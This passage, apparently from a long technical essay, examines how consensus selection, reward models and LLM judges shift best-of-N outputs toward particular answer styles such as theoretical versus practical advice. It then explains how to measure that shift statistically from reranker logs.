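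The best argument for the method is that agreement can reveal quality without anyone having to define it. Jain and colleagues give the example of a program that must return a string and leave out certain characters. Of three candidates, the first leaves out the characters but doesn't return a string, the second returns a string but includes the characters, and the third meets both requirements. The third agrees with each of the others on one requirement, while the first two agree with each other on neither. The third therefore has the highest average agreement and wins, although nobody has checked the requirements. Jain and colleagues prove that, for any number of features, a candidate with the most common value on every feature has the highest average agreement.

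This is useful if the most common value is also the right one, which is plausible for a requirement such as returning a string. But the proof also applies to a feature such as "explains before it advises", because the formula doesn't distinguish features that make an answer good from those that make it typical.

Suppose five candidates on the late colleague are equally good, and that three are theoretical and two are practical. Similarity is 0.9 between two answers in the same style and 0.6 between answers in different styles. The averages are:

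- theoretical: (2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.75
- practical: (1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.675

A theoretical answer always wins such a pool. More generally, if k of the N candidates are theoretical, with similarity s within a style and d across styles, the theoretical answers lead by:

(2k − N) × (s − d) / (N − 1)

As long as s is larger than d, the sign depends only on which style has the majority. Even a scorer with little sensitivity to style, where s − d is only 0.02, would pick the majority style if the candidates were otherwise equal. In a pool of five, though, that style would lead by just 0.005, so a small difference in content could reverse the result.

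Consensus selection favours whichever style is more common among a model's candidates, whether theoretical or practical. If 40% of the candidates are theoretical, pools of five contain three theoretical answers 23.0% of the time, four 7.7% of the time and five 1.0% of the time. A theoretical answer therefore wins on about 32% of prompts, a shift of 8 percentage points towards practical answers. If 60% are theoretical, the shift is equally large towards theoretical answers.

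| N | Theoretical share of winners if 40% of candidates are theoretical | If 60% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 21 | 17% | 83% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

In the earlier example, with its small fixed bonus and Gumbel noise, the share of theoretical winners levelled off at 52%. Here the share has no such limit, and a large enough pool almost eliminates the less common style.

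An average over all prompts can hide a similarity scorer's preference for the majority style. Suppose 80% of candidates are theoretical on half of the prompts and 20% on the other half. If the scorer always picks an answer in the style that most of the five candidates share, it picks a theoretical answer 94% of the time in the first group and 6% in the second. The overall share of theoretical answers is 50% both before and after selection, so the measured style shift is zero, even though the minority style's share in each group has fallen from 20% to 6%.

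### When a minority or a blend wins

The example assumed that practical answers resemble each other as closely as theoretical ones do. That may well be false. Lectures on motivation tend to draw on the same few theories, whereas scripts can differ in their opening line, their dates and what they ask for. Suppose similarity is still 0.9 between two lectures and 0.6 across styles, but only 0.7 between two scripts. In a pool of two lectures and three scripts, the averages become:

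- theoretical: (1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.675
- practical: (2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.65

Lectures can now win even when they are the minority in a pool. If 40% of candidates are lectures, 66% of pools of five contain two or more, so a lecture would win on 66% of prompts instead of 32%. This would be a real preference for uniform answers, and a builder who only counted how common each style was would miss it. Computing the average similarity within each style would show whether lectures really are more alike than scripts.

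An answer that blends two styles can also win. For example, a sample might contain two lectures, two scripts and one answer that is half lecture and half script. If similarity is 0.9 within a style, 0.6 between a lecture and a script, and 0.8 between the mixed answer and each of the others, the mixed answer averages 0.8. Each lecture and each script averages (0.9 + 2 × 0.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.725, so the mixed answer wins even though it is the only one of its kind.

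Eikema and colleagues give the example of a customer whose router keeps dropping its connection. The prompt asks for either troubleshooting steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Of six candidates, two give steps, three give an email and one mixes the two. Standard minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the mixed one, which breaks the instruction.

They also tested the problem on 1,000 instructions. For each one, a language model wrote 25 answers in each of four formats: a single sentence, a paragraph, a list and a table. The overall winner would also have won among candidates of its own format 39% of the time with BERTScore, which compares texts through embeddings, and 53% of the time with BLEURT, a trained similarity measure. Including similar tests on emotions and on types of conversational turn, the averages were 36% and 48%. Comparing across formats therefore often changes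 which answer wins. However, the experiment can't show whether the most common format has an advantage, because every format had the same number of candidates.

One proposed remedy is to group the candidates by format and select only within the largest group. This prevents blends from winning, but it also means the most common format always wins.

### What tests of consensus methods have measured

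Jain and colleagues mostly measured similarity by counting the distinct words that two candidates share and dividing by the size of the vocabulary, which is the same for every pair. Because they didn't divide by the length of the candidates, adding a word to an answer can never lower its score. They chose this to counter the tendency of language models to repeat themselves, but it favours long answers with a varied vocabulary. A question-similarity scorer based on embeddings may instead favour short answers.

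On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, choosing among sampled answers by the words they shared solved 53.9% with one of OpenAI's Codex models, compared with 43.5% for a random choice. The gains on ordinary text were smaller. For news summaries, a measure of word overlap with a human summary rose from 19.7 to 21.0. Returning the longest candidate did about as well as choosing at random on both tasks, so length doesn't explain the improvement. Yet when Jain and colleagues normalised a weighted version of the score, removing the advantage of varied vocabulary, its result on HumanEval fell from 55.8% to 46.2%. These comparisons measure accuracy and don't show how much longer or wordier the selected outputs were. The researchers leave to future work whether the method selects more biased or toxic outputs.

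The Radial Consensus Score, from Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, uses embeddings instead of words. It extracts the final answer from each response, embeds it as a vector uᵢ of length 1, and computes a centre:

c = Σ pᵢuᵢ, where the weights pᵢ add up to 1

It then returns the answer whose vector is closest to c. With equal weights, this gives the same ranking as the average cosine similarity to all the candidates, so the example of the three lectures applies directly. It is faster because it compares each candidate with one centre instead of every other candidate.

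The Radial Consensus Score helps when the same answer appears in different forms. On one physics question, six of ten responses gave the correct frequency, γB, but in six different forms, so voting by exact match produced a ten-way tie. The Radial Consensus Score selected a correct response. Over five benchmarks, with ten samples per question, the version with equal weights averaged 57.0% with the small model Qwen2.5-3B, against 51.6% for majority voting. With Llama3.2-3B it averaged 56.7% against 53.6%, but this was below the model's 58.3% with a single answer generated without random sampling.

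These tests reveal little about style, because the method scores only the final answer from each response. When Nguyen and colleagues embedded whole responses instead, accuracy dropped. Advice about a colleague who turns up late has no short final answer to extract, so a developer would have to embed the whole response.

In their theory, when the pool contains a correct and an incorrect group of answers, the guarantee for equal weights holds only if the correct group makes up more than half of the pool. Otherwise, they write, the method follows the majority and fails as voting does. They also consider giving more weight to candidates that are similar to the rest, but warn that this amplifies the tightest group whether or not it is correct, which would help the uniform lectures. Weighting each response by the probability that the language model assigned to it can let a minority group win,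 but would presumably favour the style the model is most likely to write.

Embedding-Based Agreement is closer to what a reranker for advice would need. It embeds the candidates, clusters them by cosine distance and returns the candidate nearest the centre of the largest cluster. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) tested it on code, mathematics and news summaries in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 52.8% when the answer was picked at random, 61.9% when the method chose from 16 candidates and 63.9% when it chose from 256. On summaries, the same model's word-overlap score rose only from 29.2 to 30.0.

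For mathematics, Ontalvilla and colleagues compared embedding whole responses with embedding only the final answers. With 256 candidates, using only the final answers gave 69.2%, more than five points better. They conclude that the embeddings remain sensitive to wording and to how the reasoning is organised, even when the responses reach the same result. This is fairly direct evidence that the form of an answer affects consensus selection, though they didn't examine which forms benefited.

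They also dropped the clusters and compared candidates with the centre of the whole pool. They describe the results as nearly equivalent, which is true for the Llama model. With Qwen3-8B and 256 candidates, however, clustering scored 89.9% and the centre of the pool 85.3%, little better than the 84.5% for a random choice. The two methods may also favour different styles.

Returning the candidate farthest from the centre cut the Llama model's accuracy to 30.0%. An unusual answer to a mathematics problem is often wrong, which is why choosing the consensus answer works so well there. But if most of a model's answers about colleagues being late are lectures, the unusual answer may be the only one that offers a script. Ontalvilla and colleagues say their method still needs testing on dialogue and long-form writing, among other tasks.

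## Which styles reward models and LLM judges favour

Reward models and LLM judges give scores that depend on an answer's length, formatting, jargon and tone as well as its quality. Researchers usually test for this with counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single attribute. If a scorer regularly gives the version with more jargon a higher score, jargon is probably the reason.

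### Where scorers and people disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five attributes: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, here meaning agreement with the user. For each attribute, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to produce two versions of each answer. In their jargon example, about the benefits of exercise, a plain sentence about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people compared the versions, and the researchers took the majority verdict as the human preference.

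They report two rates:

- The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the version with more of the attribute. The same calculation gives a skew rate for people.
- The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the scorer and the human majority prefer different versions.

A reward model that often chooses one style isn't necessarily biased, because people may prefer that style too. Reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. They differed more on length, with reward models choosing the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people choosing it in 33.7%.

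The reward models were nearly indifferent to jargon, choosing the version with it in 47.5% of pairs, whereas people chose it in only 20.9%. The miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which the models and people disagreed, was above 50%. Two judges who chose the jargon version independently, at 47.5% and 20.9%, would disagree on 49% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209), so the reward models' choices on jargon carried essentially no information about which version people would prefer.

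Miscalibration was also above 50% for vagueness, and reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time. These questions were about language processing research, so three of the researchers judged the pairs themselves because the task needed expertise. In the published example, the vague version is a series of short points under headings, while the specific version is continuous prose. Some of the apparent preference for vagueness may therefore be a preference for structure.

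Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as LLM judges. Their preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time and the reward models were close to the human rate.

Correlations show a similar pattern. For each attribute, the researchers correlated the difference between the two versions of an answer with which version won. Averaged over the five attributes, the correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so the reward model tended to prefer the version with more of an attribute, while people slightly preferred the one with less.

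With only 100 pairs per attribute, each rate has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points. All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so they may share biases that other reward models lack.

The skew rate measures how often a score rises but not by how much, which is its main weakness for someone building a reranker. A scorer that added 0.01 to the score of every answer containing a list would have a skew rate of 100% on matched pairs, but the bonus would hardly ever change which answer the reranker picks.

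### Length, hedging and agreement

Scorers can even have opposite style preferences. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four recent ones and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. Their length test used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise right answer and a verbose right answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise right answers 171 and the verbose right answers 477. A scorer unaffected by length should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether the right answer is concise or verbose.

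The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the right answer was concise, but usually picked the right answer when it was verbose. Several of the newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the right one was padded, contrary to the common belief that reward models favour long answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suspect this introduced a bias towards short ones.

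Fein and colleagues also measured length under best-of-N, with 64 candidates for each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. The within-prompt correlation between score and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. With normally distributed scores and 16 candidates, a correlation of that size would shift length by about 0.18 standard deviations. This fairly modest shift may be towards longer or shorter answers, depending on the scorer.

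Hedging had a more consistent effect. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the right answer, the reward models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, although the hedged version would mislead a user less.

One test for sycophancy added a wrong suggestion to the user's message, using only questions on which the reward model picked the right answer without the suggestion. With the suggestion added, the models favoured agreeing with the user's mistake on 24% to 63% of these questions. The DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but one of the newer models reached 58%.

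Results also varied by 2–28% depending on where the right option appeared in a list. This matters less for a reranker that scores each candidate separately, unless the candidates themselves discuss several options.

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and each reward model had some of 0.2 to 0.4. But they pooled answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N depends on the correlation within a prompt. The answers also came from 24 language models. Candidates sampled from a single model should vary less on this measure, so the finding matters most for a reranker that chooses between answers from several models.

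### Twelve biases in eighteen scorers

The broadest comparison is JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built around their taxonomy of twelve biases. They ran it on eleven LLM judges and seven reward models. To test a feature of the writing, they took pairs in which people had preferred one answer, removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. A stronger language model then checked that the better answer was still better. Their main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

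bias sensitivity rate = verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it / verdicts that were right before it

The table gives this rate for four features and five scorers. The formatting column measures what Zhou and colleagues call "beauty bias", a preference for attractive formatting.

| Scorer | Length | Formatting | Assertiveness | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (general LLM judge) | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
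| o4-mini (general LLM judge) | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Auto-J-13B (LLM fine-tuned for judging) | 73.8% | 61.9% | 45.5% | 75.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 31.8% | 38.4% | 20.6% | 38.2% |

Individual scorers differ more from one another than reward models differ from LLM judges. Auto-J, an LLM trained specifically to judge answers, was far more sensitive to all four features than general models that Zhou and colleagues prompted to act as judges. They suggest that such training can encourage a judge to rely on superficial cues.

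Equally accurate scorers can differ in how biased they are. The reward models Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 both picked the better answer in 83% of the unaltered pairs. But across all the biases that apply to reward models, the sensitivity rate was 11.4% for the Skywork model and 23.3% for the other.

A low rate does not necessarily show bias, because a scorer with unstable verdicts will also change some from right to wrong. For the Skywork model, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a difference that is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), so much of its 11.4% rate may be instability. For Auto-J, the counts were 1,149 and 201, so the added features clearly made it favour the worse answers more often.

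In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) also found a large style bias in five LLM judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It measured between 0.76 and 0.92, while the bias from the order of the answers was at most 0.04. The judges in the table are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may be less biased. But a builder can't assume so, since the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had a different length bias in place of the old one.

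### How preference data teach these habits

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 comparisons from their four reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

The second figure is surprising, because people chose the jargon version in only 20.9% of the counterfactual pairs. A likely explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers often accompanies accuracy, so training can teach a reward model to favour jargon itself, as it can with length. In a counterfactual pair, the jargon adds nothing and is easier to notice. The reward models' 47.5% lies between the two human figures, as expected if they learned partly from this association.

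Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how little data it takes to bias a reward model towards formatted answers. They started with UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons labelled by GPT-4, and removed the examples containing bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in format and the formatted one won. Finally, they trained a reward model on each mixture and measured how often it preferred the formatted version in new pairs, where 50% would mean no preference.

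| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each row combines two experiments, one that added only bold pairs and one that added only list pairs. The full dataset had 71,600 comparisons before the removal, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough to raise the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%.

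The experiment made this easy because the added pairs differed only in format, and Zhang and colleagues had removed the other formatted examples, leaving nothing in the rest of the data to counteract them. In ordinary data, a hundred pairs that favour lists would compete with many others. But the same conditions could arise by accident for a rarer attribute. If very few comparisons in a dataset compare a lecture with a script, those few may determine which one the reward model scores higher.

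The reward model still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time after the formatted examples were removed, so some of the bias remained. This preference may have come from the language model the reward model was built on, or from features of writing that tend to go with bold text.

Reward models can learn different style preferences from different annotators. In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers that were longer and contained more lists and bold text, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not. The imbalances were smaller in UltraFeedback, possibly because GPT-4 had rated those answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions instead of giving one overall rating.

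Scorers also differ in which formats they prefer. Zhang and colleagues tested seven scorers on 200 pairs of answers for each format. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with emojis 86.75% of the time, while FsfairX, a widely used reward model, preferred it only 15% of the time. Both strongly favoured bold text. In one example, GPT-4 compared two correct answers to a trigonometry problem and reversed its ranking when bold text was added to the one it had ranked lower.

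### What happens when these scorers select

Zhang and colleagues used best-of-N to measure directly how much a scorer's preferences change what users see, which tests on pairs don't show. The chat version of Llama 3 8B generated candidate answers to 805 prompts from AlpacaEval and about 2,000 from UltraFeedback, at a temperature of 1.0, which makes sampling fairly random. Four reward models from the training experiment then each selected the candidate they scored highest. One was the baseline, and the other three had been trained with added formatted pairs.

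With all four reward models, bold text and lists became more common among the selected answers as N grew. For the reward model trained on both kinds of added pair, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Reward models trained on the added pairs typically produced larger shifts than the baseline.

The baseline reward model shifted the output towards lists, although it had almost no preference for them in matched pairs (51%). Candidates with lists probably differed in some other way that it did reward, such as covering more points. A scorer can therefore shift the output towards a style without rewarding the style itself. A test on counterfactual pairs would miss this, because it holds everything else fixed.

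The reward model trained on both kinds of pair has the opposite discrepancy. It scored the list version higher in 80% of matched pairs. If it had favoured lists at that rate whenever only one of two candidates contained a list, and every prompt had a 57.1% chance of producing a list, the share of lists would have reached 72% with just two candidates. The actual share was only 64.4%, even with the largest pools. One likely reason is that real candidates differ in much more than format, so a small bonus for lists often isn't enough to decide the winner. Another is that some prompts lead the language model to write lists every time or never, so the scorer can't choose between formats.

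This experiment is the closest evidence on how a scorer's biases affect a working reranker, but the researchers had deliberately biased three of the four scorers. They also counted formats without checking whether the selected answers were better, so some of the style shift they measured may have helped users.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, studied LLM judges in a different setting, choosing which research ideas to pursue. They took 600 ideas from machine learning conference papers and had a language model rewrite each in 15 ways. Some rewrites changed only the style, such as by making the idea sound grander or more certain, and others changed the substance. Six judges then scored the ideas.

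When Ji and colleagues ranked the 600 ideas in each style and compared the result with the ranking of a plain version, 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty (about five ideas) changed. Style affected clarity scores most, which is reasonable. It affected feasibility scores second most, even though wording can't make an experiment easier to run.

Some of this change may not be bias. Two people checked a sample of the rewrites and found that 93.1% preserved the substance of the idea and 90.9% were of equal quality, so a few rewrites altered what the judges were supposed to assess. The setting also differs from best-of-N. The 600 separate ideas vary widely in quality, but candidates for one prompt are often about equally good, so style has more influence over which one wins.

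### Theoretical or practical

None of these experiments compares theoretical answers with practical ones, and there appears to be no published controlled study of whether reward models or LLM judges prefer one kind over the other. The closest evidence is about the people whose choices are used to train reward models.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues analysed seven preference datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the difference between two answers into a few features, and had a language model describe each feature. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

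Two of the features are close to the distinction between theory and practice, and they show opposite preferences for practical advice. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, answers that emphasised "actionable steps and activities over abstract mindset advice" won 17 percentage points more often. On Reddit, answers that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of actionable guidance won 10 points more often. A reward model might therefore learn to favour the script for the late colleague if trained on Community Alignment and to penalise it if trained on the Reddit data.

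Neither feature quite fits. The sentence test would exclude much of the advice to keep a positive mindset, just as it excludes "Try to be understanding". Anecdotes and encouragement are not theory either. The results are also correlations, so people may have chosen these answers for other reasons. This is less of a problem because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature even if the feature did not cause the choice.

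*Dataset Featurization* (2025) offers a hint in the other direction. It fits a simple weighted model of preferences to each of two datasets, using 50 features. For HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic, the feature with the largest positive weight was "includes educational content". For comparisons from Reddit, the features with large weights included greater length and detail and a more direct style. A lecture on theories of motivation is more obviously educational than an opening line for a difficult conversation, so a reward model trained on HH-RLHF may favour the lecture.

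Some datasets may contain few pairs that contrast a lecture with a script. Movva and colleagues note that a dataset can only measure a preference for a feature if the paired answers differ in it. If annotators rarely saw such pairs, a reward model's choice between a lecture and a script will depend mostly on what it learned about other attributes. The table lists reasonable guesses about which answer each of these attributes would favour for the question about the late colleague.

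| Preference | Answer it probably helps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Theoretical | Theories come with technical terms |
| Vagueness | Theoretical | Broad claims can cover many causes without detail |
| Lists | Practical | Steps are easy to number |
| Direct statements | Practical | Instructions rarely hedge, while claims about causes often do |
| Length | Either | Some scorers favour long answers and others short ones |
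| Concreteness | Either | It includes both specific details and complex terms |

The best reason to expect a bias towards theory is that reward models disagreed with people most on jargon and vagueness. But a script set out as numbered steps would gain from its structure and directness, which could easily outweigh the jargon in the lecture. The concreteness results don't settle this, because Zhou and colleagues measured specific details and complex terms together.

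Reading a few winning answers and guessing why they won is an unreliable way to learn which styles a scorer favours. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o explain why three reward models had scored one answer above another. They tested each explanation by adding the supposed feature to the losing answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the winning answer, which should lower its score. Only 35–38% passed both tests.

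A builder should therefore treat the direction of the style bias as unknown until they have measured it for their own scorer, on the kinds of prompt their users send. They should measure it again whenever they replace the scorer, because the new one may have learned from different comparisons and favour the opposite style.

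## Measuring the style shift in a working reranker

A builder can measure a reranker's style shift from its logs by comparing each answer the user saw with all the candidates the scorer chose from. This doesn't require access to the scorer's internals. Knowing the size and direction of the shift makes it easier to decide whether the shift is justified.

### Logging and labelling whole pools

For each prompt, the log should contain every candidate, its score, the order in which the scorer received the candidates, and the answer the system returned. If the log contains only the returned answers, there is nothing to compare them with. It should also include the sampling settings and the versions of the language model and the scorer, since changing any of these can change the style shift.

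The builder then labels every candidate, including those the reranker did not select. Simple rules are enough for some attributes. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text.

Classifying an answer as theoretical or practical requires reading it. Eight candidates for each of 400 prompts make 3,200 answers, so most builders will want a language model to apply the sentence test and people to check a sample. The labeller should see the prompt and the answer but not the score, and it should not be the scorer itself. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) points out that reusing the scores that picked a winner can overstate the winner's quality, because a candidate often wins partly because its score was too high. If one model both scores and labels, misreading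 an answer could raise its score and also change its label.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a labeller's errors affect a percentage. Sensitivity is the share of theoretical answers that the labeller marks as theoretical, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unmarked. Then:

labelled share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

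If the error rates are the same for winners as for the whole pool, the last term cancels when the builder subtracts one share from the other:

measured shift = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true shift

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, a true shift of 11 points would be measured as about 8, and dividing by 0.75 would correct it. Error rates that differ between the pools and the winners are more dangerous because they can produce a shift where none exists. For example, the labeller might tend to mistake long practical answers for theoretical ones, while the scorer favours long answers. Specificity might then be 85% in the pools but only 80% among winners. If 40% of both groups were actually theoretical, the labeller would mark 45% of the pool answers and 48% of the winners as theoretical, a false shift of 3 points. The sample that people check should therefore include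 plenty of winners, so that their error rates can be estimated separately.

People also disagree, so a labeller need not match a majority vote perfectly. *AltRA-Test* (2026) replaces one of three human annotators with a language model and tests whether the panel's agreement holds up. Rare labels need extra care. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a dataset in which 89% of texts had the top score for consistency, so a model that always gave the top score would pass its test. If only a few candidates are theoretical, a labeller that never uses that label could pass in the same way.

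### Comparing each winner with its own pool

Suppose a builder audits 400 prompts with eight candidates each. The labels show that 40% of all candidates are theoretical, and 51% of winners. For each prompt, the builder computes:

d = (1 if the winner is theoretical, otherwise 0) − (share of its pool that is theoretical)

In a pool with three theoretical candidates, d is 0.625 if one of them wins and −0.375 otherwise. The style shift is the average of d over the 400 prompts, here 11 percentage points towards theory.

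The standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of the number of prompts, following the method for paired differences that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing two models on the same questions. A builder who has only the two percentages can use the winners' share alone:

√(0.51 × 0.49 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points

The standard error of 2.5 points is normally an upper limit, because prompts with more theoretical candidates tend to have more theoretical winners, and the subtraction removes that shared variation. The 95% interval is 11 ± 1.96 × 2.5, or about 6 to 16 points. The shift is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is quite uncertain.

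The sample size here is 400, not 3,200, because candidates for the same prompt are not independent. Related prompts are not independent either. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error. If a few heavy users wrote most of the 400 prompts, the builder should group the prompts by user when calculating the standard error.

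The pool average has to include the winner, since a random choice could have picked it too. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses this baseline, measuring best-of-8 gains against a random answer from the same pool. Leaving the winner out of the average multiplies the shift by N / (N − 1), which for N = 8 would turn 11 points into 12.6.

A preference can look smaller than it is when it isn't compared with chance. In *PIKA* (2025), which tested 5,000 prompts with five candidates each, the reward model chose the longest candidate 30.8% of the time. Random choice would do so 20% of the time, so the reward model picked the longest answer about 1.5 times as often as chance. *PIKA* reported the rate as "only 30.8%" and took it as one sign that length was not the main factor. The rate doesn't show that length was the main factor, but it does show a clear shift toward longer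 answers.

### How many prompts an audit needs

Miller also gives a formula for planning the sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a true shift at the usual 5% significance level:

number of prompts = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of d / shift²

The variance of d is rarely above 0.25, which gives these cautious figures:

| True shift | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 11 points | 160 |
| 7 points | 400 |
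| 5 points | 790 |
| 3 points | 2,200 |
| 1 point | 20,000 |

Detecting a 3-point shift thus takes more than five times as many prompts as the audit above. With about 1,070 prompts, a measured shift of exactly 3 points would reach significance, but the measurement would fall below the true value about half the time, so the audit would miss a true 3-point shift that often.

The builder can often use fewer prompts by calculating the sample size from the variance measured in a first audit. If half of the prompts get theoretical answers 10% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, the variance of d is only about 0.13, and 1,150 prompts are enough to detect a 3-point shift.

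### Other pool sizes and types of prompt

Pools of eight also show what the reranker would have done with two or four candidates. Imagine drawing every possible set of four from a pool of eight. A candidate wins a set only if the other three members all score lower. In general, the candidate ranked i-th from the bottom of a pool of n wins this share of the sets of size N:

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(n, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a

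*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) uses these weights to estimate the best reward among several samples, and they work equally well for a style label. When four candidates are drawn from a pool of eight, the top-ranked candidate gets a weight of 50%, and the next four get 29%, 14%, 6% and 1%. If the theoretical candidates in the pool rank first, third and sixth, the chance of a theoretical winner is 37.5% at N = 1, 50% at N = 2, 64% at N = 4 and 100% at N = 8. Averaging these chances over all prompts gives a curve of style against N without new sampling, though N can't exceed the size of the logged pools.

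In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar calculation to estimate the quality of the selected answers. On school mathematics problems, the selected answers' average score kept rising with N, but their accuracy could peak and then fall. A builder who plots style against N may therefore want to plot quality too, measured by something other than the score.

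A judge needs to be tested at the pool size in use, even if it has already been tested on pairs. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking a verified answer from among four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it with one flawed answer at a time. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a random pick is right half the time in a pair but at most a fifth of the time in the larger sets.

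The builder should also split the results by type of prompt. Suppose half of the 400 prompts ask for advice and half for an explanation:

| Type of prompt | Theoretical candidates | Theoretical winners | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 25% | 43% | 18 ± 7 points |
| Explanation | 55% | 59% | 4 ± 7 points |
| All | 40% | 51% | 11 ± 5 points |

The users who wanted advice, such as the one with the late colleague, get most of the extra theory. The gap between the two groups is 14 points, give or take 10, so it is probably real. The types are best chosen before looking at the results, because with twenty types and no true shift in any of them, about one 95% interval would still exclude zero by chance. For a consensus method, it also helps to split the results by the majority style in each pool, since shifts in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

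### Comparisons that mislead

Comparing the reranker's answers with those of another system, such as last year's chatbot, mixes the scorer's effect with differences between the language models. If the old system gave theoretical answers 30% of the time and the new one gives them 51% of the time, the reranker would appear to have added 21 points. But the new language model writes theoretical answers 40% of the time before reranking, so 10 of those points come from the change of model. If the old figure had been 55%, the same reranker would appear to have made answers more practical.

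A less obvious error is to correlate score with theory share across all 3,200 answers at once. As in the earlier example of philosophy questions, this correlation can be positive even if theoretical answers score no higher than other answers to the same prompt.

DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of English-to-German machine translations. One scorer received only the English source text, so it gave every translation of a passage the same score, and its within-passage correlation with the human ratings was zero. Its pooled correlation was still 0.26, higher than that of BLEU (0.15) or BERTScore (0.20), because some passages are harder to translate than others.

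Reward model scores can easily lead to this error. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores, on a dataset where human ratings showed almost no variation between prompts. A builder who picked the highest-scoring answers from the whole log would therefore learn a good deal about which prompts score highly and less about which styles win.

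The builder gets the within-prompt correlation by subtracting each prompt's average score from its candidates' scores, doing the same for the attribute, and correlating what is left across all prompts. Averaging separate correlations for each prompt is less reliable, because a pool of eight is very small and DiIanni and Deutsch warn that correlations from small groups are noisy. When scores are roughly normal, the within-prompt correlation also predicts the shift, so the builder can use it to check the audit.

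### A judge that looked better than it was

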